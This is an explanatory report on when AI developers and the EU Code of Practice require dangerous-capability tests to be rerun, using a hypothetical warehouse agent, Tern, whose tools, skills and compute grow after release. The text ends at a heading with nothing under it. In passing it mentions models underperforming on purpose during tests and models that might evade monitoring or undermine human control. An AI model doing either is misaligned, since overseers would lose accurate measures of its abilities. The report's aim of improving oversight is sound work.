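# Periodic re-evaluation of dangerous capabilities in AI agents that change after release

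## What a capability test measures and what can change after it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something severely harmful, or help a person do it. The usual examples are mounting a major cyberattack and making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and many publish a safety framework, which sets out what they will do with the results. *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that at least 12 companies have such a framework (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

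Developers also commit to testing again later. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires or prompts them to retest. It may be an increase in training compute, the passage of some months, or a marked gain in capability.

Many people now use models as agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. A customer can change the scaffold at any time after the test, even if the model itself stays the same.

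### How an evaluation runs

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck today. They then need tasks that stand in for those steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which covers three kinds of assessment. The quickest takes days and compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability that attackers need but lack. If experts think that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the testers check whether the model can supply those skills. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, the most realistic kind, novices work through a harmless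 version of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Simulations may be too expensive to run for every model.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the most a system can do. They try better prompts and scaffolds, and they often use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. They also look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker they have in mind and that attacker's resources.

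A test result also depends on how much computing the model may use. A model allowed more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes, and the usual measure of its running cost) can work for longer or make more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests at several token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as only a lower bound. METR (2026), a research group that measures what agents can do, describes a common remedy, which is to let the agent use more tokens until its score levels off and then report that score. For some agents and tasks, however, the score may never level off.

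The testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. This comparison takes judgement. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes human expert performance as one benchmark. If a novice using the model still performs far below expert level on the key tasks, lack of expertise probably remains a bottleneck. Senior staff, often separate from the testing team, then decide whether to release the model with ordinary safeguards, add stronger ones or ask for more tests.

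A capability test is a snapshot evaluation. It measures one version of a system, with the tools and settings it had on the day of the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that prompting methods and tools often improve quickly after a release, so a system may gain abilities months later that it lacked at launch. It suggests leaving a safety margin (a gap between the measured capability and the threshold) to allow for such gains, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a level of capability below the one that developers consider hazardous.

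### The layers of an agent system

An agent system is a model together with its scaffold, tools, stored skills, memory and permissions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent adding a feature to a large codebase. If the model works alone, the structure of the code, the project's conventions and the state of the work must all fit in a single prompt. The task is much easier for the same model when it has a project memory, written instructions for the usual procedures and a scaffold that checks each step.

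A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after a model's main training. One example is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Adding a tool or improving the scaffold is another, and it usually leaves the weights unchanged. Weights, tools and scaffolds differ in who can change them and in how much of a change the developer would see.

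| Layer | Who can change it after release | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by issuing a new version; anyone, if the weights are free to download | Its own versions, but no changes to downloaded copies |
| Fine-tuning | The developer; business customers, if the developer sells this service; anyone with downloaded weights | Jobs that run on its own service |
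| Scaffold | The developer in its own products; business customers and skilled users in theirs; some agents, which rewrite their own | The whole design in its own products; elsewhere, only the requests that the scaffold sends |
| Tools | The same people, and agents that write tools for themselves | Calls to a tool, often without the surrounding job |
| Skills and memory | Business customers, users and the agent itself | Whatever the agent loads into a request, but not the store it comes from |
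| Run-time computing | Whoever pays the bill | Total use on its own servers |
| Permissions (the accounts, files and machines within the agent's reach) | Business customers and users | Very little, except by inference from what the agent does |
| Other agents | Business customers, users and agents that delegate work | Those that run on its own models |

Except where it mentions downloads, the table applies to a model running on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues point out that once people download the weights, they can use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. The right-hand column is then nearly empty.

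What a developer can see, even on its own servers, depends on how a request arrives. Anthropic reports that it analyses tool calls one at a time when other companies' software uses its models through the public API, and cannot reconstruct how those calls combine into longer sequences. It says it can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

An agent can add to its skills and memory in the ordinary course of its work. A skill is a stored set of instructions or code that an agent can load to do a kind of task. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) separates the two by content, with memory holding facts and experience and skills holding procedures that the agent can carry out again. Both outlast the job that produced them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore treats a new tool or a reorganised memory as a change to the agent's configuration,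 unlike the passing contents of its working memory. Such changes are quick to make and easy to undo, which is convenient for the customer but means that an agent tested on Monday may have a different configuration by Friday.

### Two units for comparing changes

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and it roughly measures how far one model is ahead of another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the formula as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as much compute as its last one, using methods that need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of performance. The new model has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute. A developer can include such a multiple in a re-evaluation trigger.

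The 3 in that sum is hard to know. The essay's best guess for the efficiency gain in one year is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A measure of training can also miss part of the training. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, posted about figures for pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward, which can raise capability a great deal without changing that loss, so a trigger that counted only the first stage would have missed the increase.

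Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure enhancements made to a model after training. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement as the enhancement.

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model that took training compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, *p\**.
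3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the gain is *C′*/*C*.

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and 55% once it has a search tool. If a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the tool's gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues worked out the gain for Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on mathematics questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

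A calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training compute tends to help with nearly everything, so that figure doesn't mean Toolformer is as good overall as a model with 20 times the compute. The ratio can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the same idea to training methods, treats the gain as a function of training compute, *C*. In one comparison that Epoch AI takes from the paper, the gain grows from 6.3 to 26 as training compute rises thirtyfold.

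A worse problem for agents is that some scaffolds let a model do things the bare model cannot do at all, such as run chemistry experiments through laboratory hardware. Step 3 then has no sensible answer, and for that reason Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. The unit works best for enhancements that make a model somewhat better at what it could already do, and those may be the less worrying ones.

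### An invented agent, from March to June

A hypothetical developer tested a model for the last time before releasing it on 1 March. The test had 50 tasks, each covering part of a break-in to a computer network, and the developer's capability threshold was 30 solved tasks. The testers gave the model a command line, a simple scaffold, an empty memory and 5 million tokens per task. The model solved 20 tasks, which left a safety margin of ten, and the developer released it with its ordinary safeguards.

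In March, a company that maintains warehouse software uses the model's API to build an agent called Tern. The company gives Tern a debugger and web access, and writes a scaffold that splits large jobs among several copies of the model.

In April the company turns on persistent memory for Tern, which now writes a note after every failed repair and saves the repairs that work as skills. By the end of the month it has 140 skills. This is plausible, since in *Learning on the Job* (2026) an agent with frozen weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

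In May the company raises Tern's budget from 5 million to 50 million tokens per job. It also gives Tern an account on its live servers, so Tern can test repairs where they will run.

In June the company joins a library through which 300 agents at other firms exchange skills. Some of those agents run on other developers' models, and one of these wrote a skill that Tern loads for determining whether a reported software flaw can be exploited. The company wants the skill to help it decide which flaws to fix first, but it would be just as useful to an intruder.

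The model's weights have not changed since 1 March, but nobody has run the test at the end of June, when Tern could solve 20 of the 50 tasks, 35, or fewer than 20. Zhou and colleagues warn that surplus memories and overlapping skills compete for the limited text a model can take in at once, and may make it follow a local procedure and lose track of the overall goal. The developer has seen only that a customer's usage went up. The text of each skill passes through its servers when Tern loads it, but as part of one request among millions, and the skill library is stored on someone else's machines.

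### Often enough, and of the right thing

One worry about Tern is that tests may not come often enough. If the developer tests every six months, its next result is due in September, and everything that happened to Tern between March and June falls between tests. Shorter intervals would help, and so would tests triggered by something the developer can observe, such as a sudden jump in a customer's computing use.

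The other is whether they test the right system. Suppose the developer tests every week with the same model, the same simple scaffold, an empty memory and 5 million tokens per task. Apart from chance variation, it will get 20 every week, however much Tern has changed. To test Tern itself, the developer would need the company's scaffold, its skills and a copy of its servers to practise on. It would have to do the same for every other business with an agent on the model.

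Even that would leave out the library through which Tern shares skills with 300 other agents. Together they form an agent population, meaning many agent systems in use at once that may pass skills, notes or results to one another. Zhou and colleagues argue that this kind of sharing shifts the unit of analysis from the individual agent to the ecosystem. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related gap in bottleneck assessments, which usually consider one model in isolation and may miss what two models with complementary strengths could do together.

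There is still a good argument for testing the model, because every agent system built on it depends on the same weights. If testers get more out of those weights than any customer ever will, a single test covers all of those systems. For Tern, the testers in February would have needed to give the model tools, skills and a budget at least as good as whatever Tern and its 300 neighbours had assembled by June.

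## What developers' safety frameworks say sets off a new test

AI companies write down in advance what will prompt a new test of a model such as Tern's, and they revise the list fairly often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. The first versions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, relied on numerical triggers, but developers have since replaced most of these with their own judgement.

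### The early numbers

Anthropic's first policy required a new test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months even without such a rise, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model could therefore pass, gain fourfold in effective compute before its next test, and still be below that level by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5. That remaining margin had to cover any gains from new tools and better prompts in the meantime.

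In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, a beta from December 2023, set the lowest compute threshold. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

How often such a trigger sets off a new test depends on a growth rate that nobody knows well. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms alone produce tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a twofold rise takes under four months, a fourfold rise about seven months and a sixfold rise about nine. A fourfold rise would take two years at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about four months at the high end.

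Anthropic first changed the testing interval, lengthening it to six months in October 2024 while keeping the fourfold trigger. It did so because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. According to a review from the same month, in the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online, the latest round of tests had finished three days late, and staff had used the time to improve their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic conceded that it could not predict such margins with confidence, and replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results.

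Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 applies when Anthropic judges a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Anthropic explains its looser approach to thresholds by saying it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

The other two companies explain their changes less fully. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, has no compute figure, and the old one appears in none of the twelve entries in its change log. According to the introduction, advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training, and OpenAI releases models more often, so it wants automated tests that can keep up. This is a likely reason for removing the figure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has neither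 a compute figure nor an interval, and its version history includes no reason for the change.

### What the calendar still sets off

Anthropic still follows a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a cut-off date and some of the models it uses internally. The cut-off can be up to 30 days before publication, a gap Anthropic introduced in July 2026 so that staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. A model released just after the cut-off may therefore not be covered by a Risk Report for about seven months, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis at release if the model is a significant advance.

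A Risk Report does not have to include a new test. For each model, Anthropic documents its evaluations, their results and any other evidence it considered. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but sets no limit on how old a result can be. If Tern's model were Anthropic's, a September report could include the February score of 20 tasks without breaching the policy.

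OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal duties, also commits it to deciding every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. This schedule follows the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI need not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. For Tern's model, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for unchanged capabilities, because the weights are the same as in March. It could therefore skip the update without checking whether Tern itself can now do more.

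OpenAI may also run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations between full assessments, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. It could use these tests to check whether the exemption applies, but it does not commit to running them every six months.

Google's framework sets no interval for retesting a released model. Once a model shows enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control, Google will assess the remaining risk "periodically". Google and Meta each review their frameworks at least once a year, but they can do so without testing any model.

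### What a gain in capability sets off

Most of the remaining triggers depend on the developer noticing a gain. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis outside its usual schedule when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model in its published analyses. For a model in internal use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

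Google says that after a round of post-training, its staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed one. They look at the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks, and they may also run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests. If they find meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, Google asks whether the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. If so, it treats the new version as a "substantial modification" and may require another full assessment.

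Google compares each update with the last fully tested version of the model, so small gains add up across updates. Suppose a developer ignores any gain of fewer than five tasks on the network break-in test, and five updates in a row add three tasks each. If staff compare each update with the one before, none of them counts, although the model has gained 15 tasks in total. If they compare each update with the last fully tested version, the second one counts because the total gain is then six tasks.

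The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* leaves more room for this kind of drift. Meta presumes that a "non-material" modification, which may be a new tool or scaffold, inherits the risk rating of the underlying model. The framework does not specify how to treat a long series of such modifications.

Meta is otherwise the most explicit of the four companies about scaffolds. For each major release, it publishes a preparedness report that describes the model's tests and safeguards. It also publishes a new report if it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase the model's dangerous capabilities, and it gives new tools, scaffolding and workflows as examples. Meta also promises a prompt update if a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier assessment, such as a move from a closed deployment to an open release.

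OpenAI has a comparable list in its Preparedness Framework. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even one for internal use only. It also tests an existing model again after a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, or after a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

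A deployment on this list sets off a new test only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. For example, once it has rated a model High for cyberattacks and put the matching safeguards in place, a further gain sets off a new test only if the model might now be Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

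### Google's early alarm

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds, to get advance warning that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment.

The gap between the alert and the threshold has to cover any growth that could happen between assessments. If capability can rise by *r* tasks a month and assessments come every *t* months, the alert must be at least *r* × *t* tasks below the threshold. With Tern's threshold of 30 tasks, a growth rate of two tasks a month and an assessment every four months, the alert can be no higher than 22. Google publishes neither a growth rate nor an interval, so outsiders can't tell whether its alerts are early enough. It may test more often or move an alert if fast progress makes the gap too small. It may also reset an alert that a model has just crossed if it finds the model still far from the threshold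 and the risks acceptable.

For an agent like Tern, *r* has to include gains from scaffolds and tools. Google partly allows for these gains by trying to test the model with the scaffolding, run-time computing and other additions that people will probably use. If the testers guess well, their score already includes much of what Tern will gain by June. For agents that customers build, this is probably the most useful commitment in any of the frameworks, though the testers can base their guess only on what they know at the time of the test.

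Google also notes that other people may work much harder to draw out a capability than Google does when assessing the risk. It makes an exception for automated AI research, but not for network break-ins. It doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google at automating AI research, so it may use its own progress there as evidence.

### Four changes to Tern

The table shows how each company's framework would apply if that company owned Tern's model and the warehouse company made one change at a time. "Fires" means that the developer must act, whatever it thinks of the change. "Discretion" means that the developer has named a condition that the change could meet, if the developer judges the change serious or novel enough. "No" means that the developer has named no condition that the change could meet. Every developer is also free to test whenever it likes, but the table does not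 count that general freedom.

| Policy | New tool | Better scaffold | Shared skill library | Ten times more run-time computing | Six months with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | No | No | No | Fires (a Risk Report is due) |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | No | Discretion | Discretion | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No | Discretion | Discretion | No | No |
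| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Fires (a decision is due) |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | No |

None of the four changes requires any of these companies to act. Anthropic's off-schedule trigger applies only when Anthropic deploys a more capable model, so a customer rebuilding a scaffold does not set it off.

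In Google's framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the discretion comes from passages about progress in the field. Google may test more often if progress has used up its safety margin. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". A scaffold that splits a job among several copies of a model might count as a new technique, and so might a library that pools the skills of 300 agents. A debugger or web access probably would not, because these are ordinary tools. A customer spending more on tokens probably would not count either, which is odd because the token budget can change a score.

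Meta's conditions and those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are broader, and any of the four changes could meet them. In practice, the developer must also know about the change. It can't see the skill library, so the discretion shown in that column is less useful than it appears.

The answers change if the developer copies the design and sells Tern as its own product. OpenAI's list of agentic systems, major new features and changed deployment conditions could then cover all four changes, and Meta's examples explicitly include tools and scaffolding. Google compares versions after a round of post-training, which a new scaffold doesn't need. Anthropic's trigger still depends on the model, and this model would be no more capable than the one already analysed.

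### Why training compute misses these changes

A compute trigger compares a model's effective compute with that of the last model tested. Tern runs on the same weights in June as in March, so the ratio is 1 and would stay 1 for as long as the company used that model. Neither OpenAI's old twofold trigger nor Anthropic's fourfold one would ever fire. The early time-based triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were meant to cover changes that leave the weights the same.

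A developer could try to fix the trigger by converting each change into a compute-equivalent gain. A search tool with a gain of 5 would then set off a fourfold trigger. But measuring that gain requires running the model with the tool and scoring its performance, which is much of the work the trigger was meant to prompt.

Compute measures can miss large gains even when the weights do change. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pre-training loss as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked the large steps in AI since GPT-3.5 and stays informative after older benchmarks have become too easy. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge as its models' loss fell below 0.8.

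Jared Kaplan's post of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to this proposal. Besides comparing GPT-4o with o3, Kaplan gave figures for Anthropic's own models. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index. Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

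In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's published graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although almost three years separate them. A developer that retested only after a marked fall in loss would have had little reason to test GPT-5.2.

Raw training compute has a similar weakness. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but only as well as the developer can estimate their effect.

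Kaplan's evidence is about training, and Tern has not been trained since March, so the evidence applies to it only indirectly. If a measure of training can miss a gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3, it will also miss a gain that involves no training. Kaplan would rather have developers run capability benchmarks after all training is complete, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also bring in resident outside auditors and wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Benchmarks run after training would have detected the gain in o3, but they would detect Tern's gains only if someone ran them on Tern.

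### OpenAI's lower bound

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI repeats the statement in its Frontier Governance Framework. A low score on one test is therefore limited evidence that a model lacks a capability.

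A test score may be only a lower bound on the most that anyone could get from the model in use. If so, a score at or above the capability threshold means that the model has reached the threshold, and the developer knows that it needs stronger safeguards. If the score is below the threshold, the model's actual capability could be on either side of it.

To release the model with ordinary safeguards, the developer needs to believe that *A* is below *T*. The test did not measure later gains, so the developer has to assume that they will be smaller than the gap between *M* and *T*. Tern's model solved 20 tasks and the threshold was 30, so the belief that it will stay below the threshold depends on a forecast that later gains will add fewer than ten tasks.

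*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies justify their releases partly by citing upper bounds on risk. If OpenAI is right about elicitation, the test alone can't establish such a bound.

OpenAI makes some allowance for this. It applies safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. That is a sensible response to having only a lower bound on capability, though it puts safeguards on some models that may not need them. But the Safety Advisory Group may also conclude that a model lacks High capability because its scores on automated tests fell short of levels OpenAI chose beforehand. That conclusion is sound only if those levels are far enough below the real threshold to allow for later gains, and OpenAI does not publish the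 size of that gap.

Meta takes nearly the opposite position. It aims for "maximum elicitation" and says the result captures the upper bound of risk. Meta tests the model as part of a system, with the scaffolding and tools available for the intended deployment. The upper-bound claim may be fair on the day of release for products whose scaffolds Meta controls, but it is harder to defend for a scaffold that a customer writes three months later. If scaffolds keep improving as OpenAI expects, Meta's upper bound will eventually go out of date, and Meta doesn't estimate when.

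### Numbers or judgement

Anthropic's experience is a good argument against rigid schedules. The three-month schedule led to more rounds of testing, but some of them were worse. A rushed test can be more dangerous than a late one, because poor elicitation gives a low score, which looks reassuring.

Thresholds have also been hard to define exactly. Anthropic says its threshold for AI that automates AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 it defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had doubled their productivity. In July it revised the definition again, to settle how it applies if AI speeds up research but something else keeps overall progress level.

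Developers can also game a numerical threshold. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pre-training loss alone might lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. Developers have less reason to game a threshold that only triggers a test, but a company in a hurry could still keep an update just below a fourfold rise to avoid one.

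The old commitments were also less binding than they appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The policy also said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that the company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

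The main objection to discretion is that the company that decides whether a gain is "material" also pays for the test and bears any delay. A date or a number gives employees, directors and auditors a definite standard to check against. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can easily establish whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but would find it much harder to dispute the company's judgment of whether a model was "significantly" more capable. Compute figures were always somewhat harder to check from outside, because companies usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, but insiders and auditors could check them.

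Discretion is also partly circular, because the developer must judge whether capability has risen enough to justify measuring it, often with little evidence until it has measured. For a new version of a model, the developer can run quick benchmarks to help it decide, but it can't run them on Tern because it doesn't have Tern.

These arguments are stronger against compute multiples than against fixed time intervals. A compute multiple misses changes that involve no training, so dropping it would sacrifice little when testing agents like Tern. A fixed interval triggers a test even if nobody has noticed a change, and anyone can check whether the developer met it. Anthropic complained in 2024 that three months was too short, but it still uses a fixed interval today. Google and Meta could add one with modest effort and make it long enough for careful work.

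A testing schedule doesn't specify which system to test. OpenAI's promise to test with the best scaffolds available at the time would help with that choice, as would Google's attempt to anticipate what people will build. Neither company commits to testing agents with a customer's own stored skills, or with a library that 300 agents share.

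## What laws and codes require between releases

The European Union's AI Act is law, so companies can't change it as they can their own safety frameworks. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks (large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act as relatively vague about how to do this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides more detail. One of its three chapters covers safety and security, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the official English text.

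### Legal standing and enforcement

Companies covered by the Act must comply with it, and they can show that they do by voluntarily signing the Code and following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

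The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

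The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the questions were about independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and that the requests did not by themselves establish a breach.

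### Light tests, full assessments and monitoring

Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter, signatories keep assessing a model throughout its life. They run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points, which they may define by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computing used when a model runs, and affordances are what a system can act on, such as its tools and the machines it can reach. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the chapter's standards for elicitation, staffing or outside evaluators.

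Four of the six items on that list can trigger a test without further training, so the list suits agents better than the compute multiples in the first company frameworks. But the items are only examples. Each provider chooses its own trigger points, then describes and justifies them in its framework. If a provider chose only training compute and development stages, Tern's tenfold rise in run-time computing would not trigger a test.

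In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one (partly through rigorous model evaluations) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must do this before release, and again whenever it has to send the AI Office a new report. An incident or a worrying result from a light test can also lead to a full assessment. The provider need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", so even a full assessment may rely partly on old test results.

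When deciding what is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for weak elicitation. Tern's developer would have to justify its margin of ten tasks on those grounds. The chapter sets no minimum margin and gives no method for calculating one.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring from a model's release until the provider withdraws it from the market. The monitoring is meant to show whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the provider's report needs an update. The chapter gives eleven example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must consider these examples but need not adopt them all. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model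 and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

A provider must monitor the model inside the products it builds itself, but it has no matching duty for products that its customers build.

### When a provider must report again

Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

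Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the report's reasoning has been "materially undermined". Examples include one of the listed conditions coming about, a serious incident, and new evidence that the old tests were inaccurate. A material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", also counts, as does a material change in its "use and/or integrations into AI systems".

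If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. In other cases, it should finish them "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update, which the chapter does not define in days.

There is also a fixed schedule. For its most capable models on the market, a provider must send an updated report "at least every six months", based on a full assessment. Any of three exemptions releases it from this duty:

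1. The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report. (Propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways.)
2. The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The "and/or" in the first exemption is ambiguous. If it means "or", unchanged capabilities are enough for the exemption and a provider could ignore a new tool, whereas if it means "and", the new tool ends the exemption. The chapter's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing risk, which favours the stricter reading. A provider such as OpenAI, which uses this exemption in its own framework, would then have to show more than that the weights are the same.

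The third exemption is less strict about changes around the model. The provider compares scores on lightweight benchmarks, looks for new risk scenarios, and checks for known differences in capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but not affordances. A model already on the market when the Code was published can serve as the reference without the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

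The phrase "most capable models" may matter more than any of the exemptions. Suppose Tern's developer releases a much stronger model in July. The March model may then no longer be among its most capable. If so, the report planned for September would no longer be due. The warehouse company could keep using the old model and adding skills for another year, and only the "reasonable grounds" test would remain to prompt an update from the developer.

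Measure 1.3 adds a yearly review of the provider's framework, or an earlier one if the provider has reason to think the framework, or its own compliance, is no longer adequate. The review covers whether the provider followed its procedures and how people will use its models over the next 12 months, but it doesn't have to include a test.

### Whether the Code reaches Tern

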